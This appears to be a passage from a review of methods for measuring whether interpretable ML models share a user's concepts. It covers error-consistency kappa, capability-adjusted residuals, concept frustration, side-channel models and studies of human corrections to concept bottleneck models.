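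### When the user's labels are the target

Agile Modeling and the systems that followed it measure concept alignment as accuracy on the user's labels, so it makes no sense to ask whether alignment raised or lowered that accuracy.

A single accuracy score also doesn't show why a classifier fails. One that gets 20% of "healthy food" images wrong may have learned a different concept of healthy food from the user's, or it may be unable to recognise a salad in a dark photograph. Switching to a stronger vision model could raise accuracy from 80% to 85% just by classifying the dark photographs correctly.

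A second user would help to separate the two. Suppose two people with different ideas of healthy food label the same test images, and each trains a classifier. The numbers here are invented:

| | First user's labels | Second user's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained by the first user | 84% | 76% |
| Classifier trained by the second user | 74% | 80% |

Each classifier agrees more with the person who trained it than with the other person, by 8 points for one and 6 for the other, an average of 7. If the two people disagree about 15% of the images, two perfect classifiers would each show a difference of 15 points, so these classifiers have captured about half of what distinguishes the two users. If both classifiers got better at recognizing dark photographs, all four agreement rates would rise, but the differences would stay about the same as long as the users agree about most of those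 photographs.

Stretcu and colleagues tested the user's and the crowd's classifiers only on the user's labels, so their results can't show whether the crowd's classifiers were worse in general or only worse at matching the user's labels.

### How refitting blurs differences

To test whether a model represents things as people do, researchers often fit an extra layer that converts the model's internal values into predictions of people's judgements. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) examined whether the model that best predicts these judgements after fitting is also the one most like the people who made them.

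They used about 4.5 million judgements from a dataset called THINGS. In each trial, a participant saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. Let X be the table of a vision model's internal values for the photographs, and let W be a fitted table of weights that rescales and mixes those values. The similarities between photographs are then

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

and the probability that the model picks photograph a from a, b and c is

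P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

The more alike b and c are, the more likely a is to be the odd one out. T controls how random the choices are. If T is 1 and the similarities are 2 for cat and dog, 1 for dog and teapot, and 0 for cat and teapot, the model picks the teapot about 67% of the time.

Nobody knows which model is truly closest to people, so Avitan and Golan ran simulations in which they knew the right answer:

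1. They fitted W to the human judgements for each of 20 vision models, and set T so that the model's choices varied as much as people's do.
2. They picked one model as the source and had it generate artificial judgements.
3. They refitted all 20 models to these judgements from scratch, including the source, and recorded which one best predicted new judgements.

If predictive accuracy identifies the right model, the model that generated the judgements should have the highest accuracy. This test was repeated 600 times for each amount of data, with each of the 20 models generating the judgements 30 times, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The generating model had the highest accuracy less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training judgements, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million.

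Giving every model the same number of fitted weights didn't help, so differences in that number don't explain the failures. Adding ten more models lowered the success rate to about 70%. The mistakes were also systematic. One version of CLIP often scored highest on judgements that another model had generated. The hardest models to recover tended to be those whose similarities changed most when the researchers fitted them to human data.

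A less flexible W made the source easier to identify, but the models predicted real human judgements less accurately. With the most flexible W, several models came close to the best score possible given how inconsistent human judgements are, and none was significantly better than all the others.

Suppose a developer fits a layer to a model's internal values, and the layer reproduces the clinician's "anxiety" labels. If the layer becomes part of g, the clinician will be using the fitted concept, so its match with her labels is what matters. But the good fit doesn't show that the underlying model already had a concept like hers, or that it came closer to having one than another model that fits almost as well.

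The right model was always among the candidates in the simulations, which made them easier than reality in this respect. Avitan and Golan recommend testing on images chosen to make the models disagree. Similarly, a clinician comparing definitions of anxiety would do best to choose patients whom the definitions classify differently.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree, even if they work in completely different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this by asking whether two observers make mistakes on the same cases. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong will be

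c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The corrected score compares this with the observed share, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose both classifiers are 90% accurate. By chance they would both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If the observed figure is 90%, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Both are then wrong in 5% of cases, five times as often as expected by chance.

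Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to people and 16 image-recognition networks. The κ between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, did not make more human-like mistakes.

The correction doesn't completely remove the influence of accuracy. On silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. A person and a network with those accuracies must differ in whether they are right in at least 21% of cases, so κ can't exceed about 0.56 even if the network never succeeds where the person fails.

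The score also needs a lot of data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-examined influential comparisons between networks and people and found that many of the results were not statistically reliable. It recommends at least 1,000 trials per classifier and accuracy around 75%, never above 90%. The line-drawing experiment had 160 trials per observer.

This version of κ is uninformative when a user's own labels define the right answer, because she is then 100% accurate by definition. For a model with accuracy p, expected and observed agreement with her both equal p, so κ is zero for any imperfect model. The measure therefore works only if the right answer is defined independently of her labels, such as by whether the patient later received an antipsychotic. One could then check whether the clinician and the model mispredict the same patients.

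One can compare concepts directly by applying the same formula to the labels, replacing the accuracies with how often the user and the model each assign the label. If a clinician and the model each label 20% of patients anxious, they will agree on 68% of patients by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a κ of about 0.69. This corrects for how common the concept is, but it can't detect leakage in a concept's numerical value.

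A formula can also assume the wrong chance level. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, re-examined a test in which people see images that strongly activate part of a network and then choose which of two new images would activate it too. When the researchers replaced the first images with uninformative ones, people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out one of the answers. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 as more interpretable, by 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when each network is measured against its own baseline.

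### Comparing models of equal accuracy

If two models predict equally well, accuracy can't explain a difference in their concepts. In the CelebA results of Debole and colleagues, the standard CBM and Naïve both have an F1 of 0.95 and use the same kind of image network, so they differ mainly in who labelled the concepts. The standard CBM has an AUC of 0.75 and a LEAK score of 0.41, while Naïve has an AUC of 0.51 and a LEAK score of 0.99. A user who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer the standard CBM, even though its concepts are much better.

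But among models selected for equal accuracy, poor concepts will tend to come with more leakage, even if the two are unrelated among models in general. This is because a model with poor concepts can reach the same F1 as a model with good ones only if it gets information from somewhere else. A matched pair shows that models with equal accuracy can have very different concepts, but it can't show how much improving the concepts would usually help or harm prediction.

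A stricter approach is for researchers to train the models themselves and vary only one factor. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* to settle whether networks process images more like people do when they learn to classify images (discriminative training) or to model what images look like (generative training). The networks in earlier comparisons had also differed in architecture and data. The 11 networks in this study shared architecture, scale and data, and differed only in α, the weight on generative training, which ranged from 0 to 1.

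On all six comparisons with human vision, the best network had an intermediate α, between about 0.3 and 0.8. A previous study had found that a generative model predicted people's judgements of glossiness better than a classifier did, and presented this as evidence for generative learning. But with the architecture fixed, the purely discriminative network predicted these judgements better than the purely generative one, which suggests that the earlier advantage came from the architecture.

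However, the networks did not have equal accuracy. Chang Ortega and colleagues also define the best network as the one closest to the human reference point on each benchmark's plot, and four of the six plots have accuracy as one axis. A network could therefore move away from the human point just by classifying worse. For shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape instead of texture, scores became steadily more human-like as α increased, so the best α is intermediate partly because of accuracy. The result for uncertainty is easier to interpret, because the network at α = 0.8 best matched the spread of people's answers on that measure alone, without counting accuracy.

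### Removing what capability explains

If models differ in general ability, the more capable ones may match the user better simply because they are more capable. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tried to separate this match from general ability in 14 language models. By "task alignment" they mean identifying which task a user has in mind before starting it. Unlike in concept alignment, the model must match a complete task description, and no named concept feeds into a later prediction. But the problem has the same structure, because they also want to measure how well a model understands a person separately from how well it performs.

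The user is a language model that knows the full task but begins with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and reveals more as the conversation goes on. After each turn, in a separate thread, the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks. The main score, CommitRank, depends on where the true task stands when the assistant decides to start:

CommitRank = 1 − (rank − 1) / 14

The true task scores 1 if it is ranked first and 0.5 if it is ranked eighth. With the vaguest opening requests, the models ranked the true task first only 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding.

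In shopping, the 14 models were almost equally capable, scoring between 81.1% and 88.4% on a product-ranking test when they received the full specification. Their CommitRank scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, and such small differences in capability don't easily explain so wide a range. But the capability test involved no conversation, so the models may still have differed in other abilities, such as asking useful questions.

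In professional work and coding, capability varied widely, so the researchers removed its influence statistically. The idea is to predict each model's alignment from its capability and keep only the difference:

residual = observed alignment − alignment predicted from capability

If models at a given level of capability typically have a CommitRank of 0.60 and one of them scores 0.70, its residual is +0.10. Capability explained 43% of the variation in CommitRank in professional work and 50% in coding. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39% in both. The evidence for this component is weaker in professional work, where it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

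Models that were good at identifying the task in one setting also tended to be good at it in the others. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, and averages 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. Across the three settings it was 0.62, and 0.58 after the researchers removed the influence of capability. A W of 0.58 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.37 between pairs of rankings. So some models seem to be consistently better at this than their capability predicts, but the tendency is moderate.

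Residuals can overstate or understate alignment. If the capability score is imprecise, some real capability stays in the residual and looks like alignment. This is a serious possibility here, because Dai and colleagues took the scores for professional work and coding from a public leaderboard but ran their own tests with the models' reasoning turned off or as low as possible. If understanding people is part of what makes a model capable, removing capability also removes some of the alignment.

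Another experiment in the same study separates the ability to conduct a conversation from the ability to draw the right conclusion from it, without any statistical adjustment. When human participants played the assistant in 50 shopping conversations, they identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the typical model. When the models instead guessed the product from transcripts of the humans' conversations, their median accuracy rose to 49.5%. The models could draw the right conclusion from a good conversation, so their weakness lay in how they conducted their own. However, the conversations covered only five products, and the humans did worse than every model on another of the study's scores, which gives credit for ranking the right product near the top and subtracts a little for each turn.

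In a concept-based model, we can similarly give f the user's own concept values instead of g's output. This shows how much of the error comes from the concepts and how much from the way f uses them.

### More capable vision models

Colin and colleagues also measured how well people understand the features of six vision models. Two (ViT-S and ViT-B) were trained to classify labelled images, and four were general-purpose models trained on much larger collections. The researchers extracted features from each model with a sparse autoencoder and showed participants images that strongly activated each feature. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, and others described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

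| Model | Finding the feature (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Greater capability did not make the models' features easier to understand. The four general-purpose models classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than the two older ones, but people understood their features less well than those of ViT-B, which is about the same size.

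The paper goes further and calls interpretability and task performance largely unrelated, because none of the correlations between them was significant. With only six models, a correlation needed a magnitude above about 0.81 to be significant. The correlations with classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with more capable models tending to be harder to understand.

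People understood features better in models whose features respond to small, well-defined regions, and in models that group objects into broad categories as people do. Agreement with people about fine visual similarities made no detectable difference.

This study measured whether people in general could work out what an unnamed feature responds to, which is easier than matching what one user means by a name. It also suggests that asking users whether they understand a feature is a poor check, because participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model whose features they were worst at finding.

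## What alignment costs in accuracy and what people gain from it

A model can match the user's concepts perfectly and still predict badly, because those concepts may leave out information the task requires. Aligned concepts are worth this loss of accuracy only if they help people in some other way, such as making the model's mistakes easier to notice.

### Two poles and an unknown depth

A missing concept can also distort the relationship between known ones. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat. She describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. In her experience, moving towards one pole takes her away from the other. Then she dives into the ocean and gets closer to both, which she can't explain because she has no concept of depth.

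The researchers call this concept frustration, a term borrowed from the physics of magnets. Greater depth shortens both distances, which on its own would make them rise and fall together. But the two distances usually move in opposite directions. For two known concepts r and l and an unnamed direction j in the model's internal activity, frustration occurs when

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj S_lj)

Z_rl is the similarity between the two known concepts as a bottleneck model has learned them. S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the unnamed direction, which comes from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose all three similarities are −0.5. Then S_rj × S_lj is +0.25 but Z_rl is negative, so the signs conflict. The pair's frustration score is the largest absolute value of this product among all the conflicting directions.

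"Contradiction" is a strong word for this pattern, because the hours a person spends asleep, at work and at leisure can all be negatively correlated with each other without inconsistency. The score also takes Z_rl from the model and doesn't measure how a user expects her concepts to relate.

### Weighting similarity by the task

Ordinary (Euclidean) similarity treats every feature alike, including those that don't affect the outcome. Parisini and colleagues instead weight features by their effect on a separate black-box model, which predicts the outcome without using concepts. For a case with internal activity a, the weighting is

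F(a) = p(1 − p) g gᵀ

Here p is the predicted probability, and g measures how strongly the model's score changes with each number in a. The factor p(1 − p) gives more weight to uncertain predictions. The researchers average F over cases with p between 0.2 and 0.8. The similarity between directions q and d is then qᵀFd, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose q is (1, 3) and d is (1, −1). Their ordinary dot product is 1 − 3 = −2, so the two vectors seem opposed. If only the first number affects the outcome, the weighted product is 1, and they agree.

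For any single case, F compares directions only along g, and three signs along one line can't conflict. Frustration can therefore appear only if the black-box model responds to different features in different cases, so the score would always be zero if that model were linear.

The researchers tested the score by simulating a search for treasure on a flat Earth and a round one, 50 times each. Weighted frustration averaged 0.126 on the flat Earth and 0.198 on the round one (p ≈ 0.006). Ordinary similarity gave 0.049 and 0.045, a difference that could be chance. The flat Earth was supposed to have no frustration, so a score like 0.15 means little without a baseline.

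### The best accuracy the concepts allow

Parisini and colleagues also derive the highest accuracy that any model can reach from the known concepts alone. They assume that all concepts follow a joint normal distribution, and that the outcome is "yes" when a weighted sum of them, plus noise, is above zero. The best accuracy is then

1/2 + (1/π) arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]

- **T₁** is the signal from the known concepts themselves.
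- **T₂** is positive if the missing concepts, as far as the known ones reflect them, push the outcome in the same direction as the known ones, and negative if they push against them.
- **T₃** is the amount of the missing concepts' signal that a model can recover through the known ones.
- **T₄** is the signal that stays out of reach, and σ² is the noise.

Suppose a clinician's only concept is anxiety severity, but sleep loss matters equally. Let T₁ and T₄ both be 1, with no noise. If anxiety and sleep loss are unrelated, T₂ and T₃ are zero and the best accuracy is 75%. If they tend to rise together, with a covariance of 0.5, T₂ is 0.5, T₃ is 0.25, and the best accuracy is 81%. If the covariance is −0.5, T₂ is −0.5 and the best accuracy falls to 65%, because the effects of anxiety and sleep loss partly cancel out.

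The missing concept also changes the weight that the clinician reads. Anxiety has a true weight of 1 in all three cases, but the best predictor gives it 1.5 when lost sleep accompanies it and 0.5 when the two move in opposite directions. So even if "anxiety" means exactly what she thinks, its weight can include the effect of something she has no concept for.

The researchers then trained models on 600 simulated datasets, each with 50 concepts, of which 10 to 40 were known. In the "consistent" datasets, the missing concepts reinforced the relationships among the known ones.

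| Missing concepts | Black-box accuracy | Bottleneck accuracy | Concept error | Frustration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the known ones | 93.5% | 78.3% | 2.1 | 0.016 |
| Consistent with them | 93.6% | 71.8% | 40.9 | 0.028 |
| Frustrating | 93.6% | 69.9% | 63.7 | 0.037 |

Frustration typically lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points compared with the consistent datasets (95% interval 1.0 to 2.3). Models were much less accurate on both the frustrated and consistent datasets than on the independent ones, which the formula doesn't explain. T₃ is positive when missing concepts are related to known ones, and T₂ averaged close to zero in these simulations, so the best possible accuracy should usually have been higher than on the independent datasets. The concept errors show that the models fell short of it because they learned the known concepts badly.

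The researchers used real data to compare models with two concepts to models with a third, frustrating concept added. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend to oppose each other, but the intensity of sentiment rises with both. Adding intensity raised accuracy from 72.8% to 80.5%. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. Adding solid wing pattern to the concepts of white upperparts and gull-like shape raised accuracy from 63.9% to 75.5%.

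Frustration between the original two concepts fell from 0.045 to 0.005 on the headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 on the birds. Both drops were just significant (p = 0.049), but the gains in accuracy were not (p = 0.058 and 0.097). The researchers also didn't try a third concept that was relevant but not frustrating, so any useful third concept might have raised accuracy as much.

### Accepting the loss or adding a side channel

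The simplest response is to accept lower accuracy. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that makes a three-way judgement about pain from sheep's faces. When restricted to eight concept values, the model reached a κ of 0.524 against the correct answers, compared with 0.609 for a model that offered no explanation. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's hospital experiment, their method trailed a random forest by about six percentage points. In return, it remains fully true that the model uses the user's concepts, provided that g matches them.

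A side channel gives f some extra information z that bypasses the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write the prediction as

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

with the sum running over all values of c and z. To measure how much the model relies on z, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution that is the same for every case. The Sidechannel Independence Score, or SIS, is the share of predictions that stay the same.

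Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. Debot and Marra therefore add a loss term that penalises differences between predictions with and without the side channel. In a model that judged whether a celebrity was young, this lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so the model had been relying on its side channel for almost no benefit. The largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "gray hair".

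With a side channel, the user can say only how often the concepts alone would have led to the same answer. This figure, the SIS, can mislead her. If the full model predicts "no" for 90% of patients, and predicts "no" for everyone without the side channel, the SIS is 90% even though the concepts don't distinguish between any two patients. The score also can't detect leakage within the concepts. The paper suggests that the score is accurate to within two percentage points for 1,000 test cases, but the inequality it cites guarantees only about four.

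Sometimes the limitation lies in f. If doctors prescribed a drug when exactly one of two conditions was present, a linear f could not express the rule, so it would need a side channel even though the concepts were complete. A more flexible f could express the rule without changing what any concept means, but it would be harder to read.

### Making definitions more flexible or adding a concept

Allowing some flexibility, such as the exception for patients who take lorazepam for seizures, brings the model's concept of "anxiety" closer to the clinician's, but it can't supply a concept she lacks.

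Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is often necessary for good accuracy, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. In experiments on the bird photographs, shortening the concept list did more harm to models whose training limits leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model predicts well and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage benign leakage, training should also minimise the model's error when all its concepts have their true values.

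A clinician could then correct "anxiety" and expect a better prediction. But because of the leakage, she couldn't assume that the model's original value measured only anxiety. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That is true, but in a strict bottleneck the missing information shows up as lower accuracy, whereas leakage hides it in a concept with a familiar name. A side channel at least keeps the extra information separate. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leaked information may make corrections unreliable when the data change.

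The remaining option is to keep the strict bottleneck and add the missing concept, as Parisini and colleagues did with the intensity of sentiment. The model's concepts then match the user's only after she has learned the new one. Intensity is easy to grasp, but an unnamed direction in a network may not be. Someone must work out what the direction represents, name it and label examples.

Learning the new concept may also change the old ones. Once the traveller understands depth, she no longer expects the distance to one pole to grow whenever the distance to the other shrinks. If a clinician's idea of "anxiety" changed in this way, her earlier labels would no longer be the right standard for the model. Parisini and colleagues measured changes in the model's concepts but did not test whether people could learn the added ones.

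### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

Human corrections could make up for the accuracy lost to a bottleneck. *Measuring What Matters* defines the gain from a concept-based model as

Gain = accuracy after human corrections − accuracy of a black-box model

If the bottleneck starts six points behind, corrections must add more than six points before it is worth using on this measure. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), simulated corrections that replaced every wrong concept value with the true one raised the AUC for cancer diagnosis by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for nodules. The simulation assumes someone who knows which values are wrong and always fixes them properly.

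*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* tested corrections by real people. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that diagnosed about 70% of them correctly. In a second study, 104 lay people played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Half had a model with 98.9% accuracy on its test data, and half had one with 81.3%. Some players saw only the suggestion, some also saw the concepts, and some could change them.

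The researchers measured trust by agreement with the model, which is different from making correct decisions. Someone who always copies a model that is right 70% of the time agrees with it completely but is still wrong 30% of the time.

The experts agreed with the model in 81.8% of cases when they left the concepts alone, and with its original answer in 65.6% when they changed at least one. The researchers infer that making changes helped the experts trust the model about as much as was warranted. But an expert who already doubts an answer is more likely to change concepts, so the lower agreement may reflect doubts the experts already had. The experts who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. No expert worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped them.

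Blackjack players made better decisions when they saw the concepts. With the accurate model, players who saw the concepts made the correct move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), though each group had only 13 people.

Changing the concepts increased players' agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their decisions. On moves where players changed a concept, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 76.7% of the time and with its last suggestion 83.3% of the time. They may have agreed more often without trusting the model more, because they could adjust the concepts until it suggested the move they already preferred.

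People's changes often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's predictions mostly stayed the same or got worse. Only the less accurate Blackjack model tended to improve. Bogani and colleagues conclude that the models and the people relied on different concepts. Disagreement about what the concepts meant can hardly explain the Blackjack results, because those concepts were facts such as the player's card total. Participants also made many of the changes to see how the model would respond. Bogani and colleagues add that participants had to set yes-or-no concepts with sliders, which may have confused them.

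### Emails and sparrows

The two studies by Bogani and colleagues were larger, with 705 participants in total, and included people who worked without help. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right.

| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

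On emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, and adding concepts made no significant difference overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts without being able to edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), but it is direct evidence that concepts can help people notice a model's errors. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer.

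Participants mostly edited concepts that were wrong. They changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones on sparrows, and 22% and 9% on emails. Decisions were correct more often with edits than without on sparrows (88% versus 79%), but not on emails (82% versus 83%).

One possible reason is that people disagree more about the email concepts, such as whether a message has an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow labels and 74% of the email labels. A participant who edits a vague concept may apply a different meaning from the one f was trained on. But the tasks also differed in other ways, including how familiar they were.

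About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. Some of that advantage may come from differences between people who choose to edit and people who don't. Excluding people who never edited produced no comparable gain on emails.

Bogani and colleagues also explored whether wrong concepts make people reject correct predictions, using sparrow images that the model had classified correctly. Each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72 among people who could see but not edit the concepts, and by 1.21 among those who could edit them. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither effect was significant on its own, and no image had more than two wrong concepts.

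*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations made people's decisions worse, especially those of non-experts. In an experiment on architectural styles, people also did worse when they later worked alone. The explanations in these experiments were clearly wrong. A concept of "anxiety" that also responds to insomnia would be right for most patients, so a clinician might be slower to notice the problem.

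Liu and colleagues found that people decide better with examples they see as similar, which is encouraging, but the study used pooled judgements of similarity rather than named concepts. Participants in the Blackjack, dermatology, email and sparrow studies all worked with concepts that someone else had defined. Researchers could measure the benefit of a personal match by giving each clinician two equally accurate models, one using her own concept of anxiety and one using a colleague's, without telling her which is which. They could then compare how often she catches each model's mistakes.
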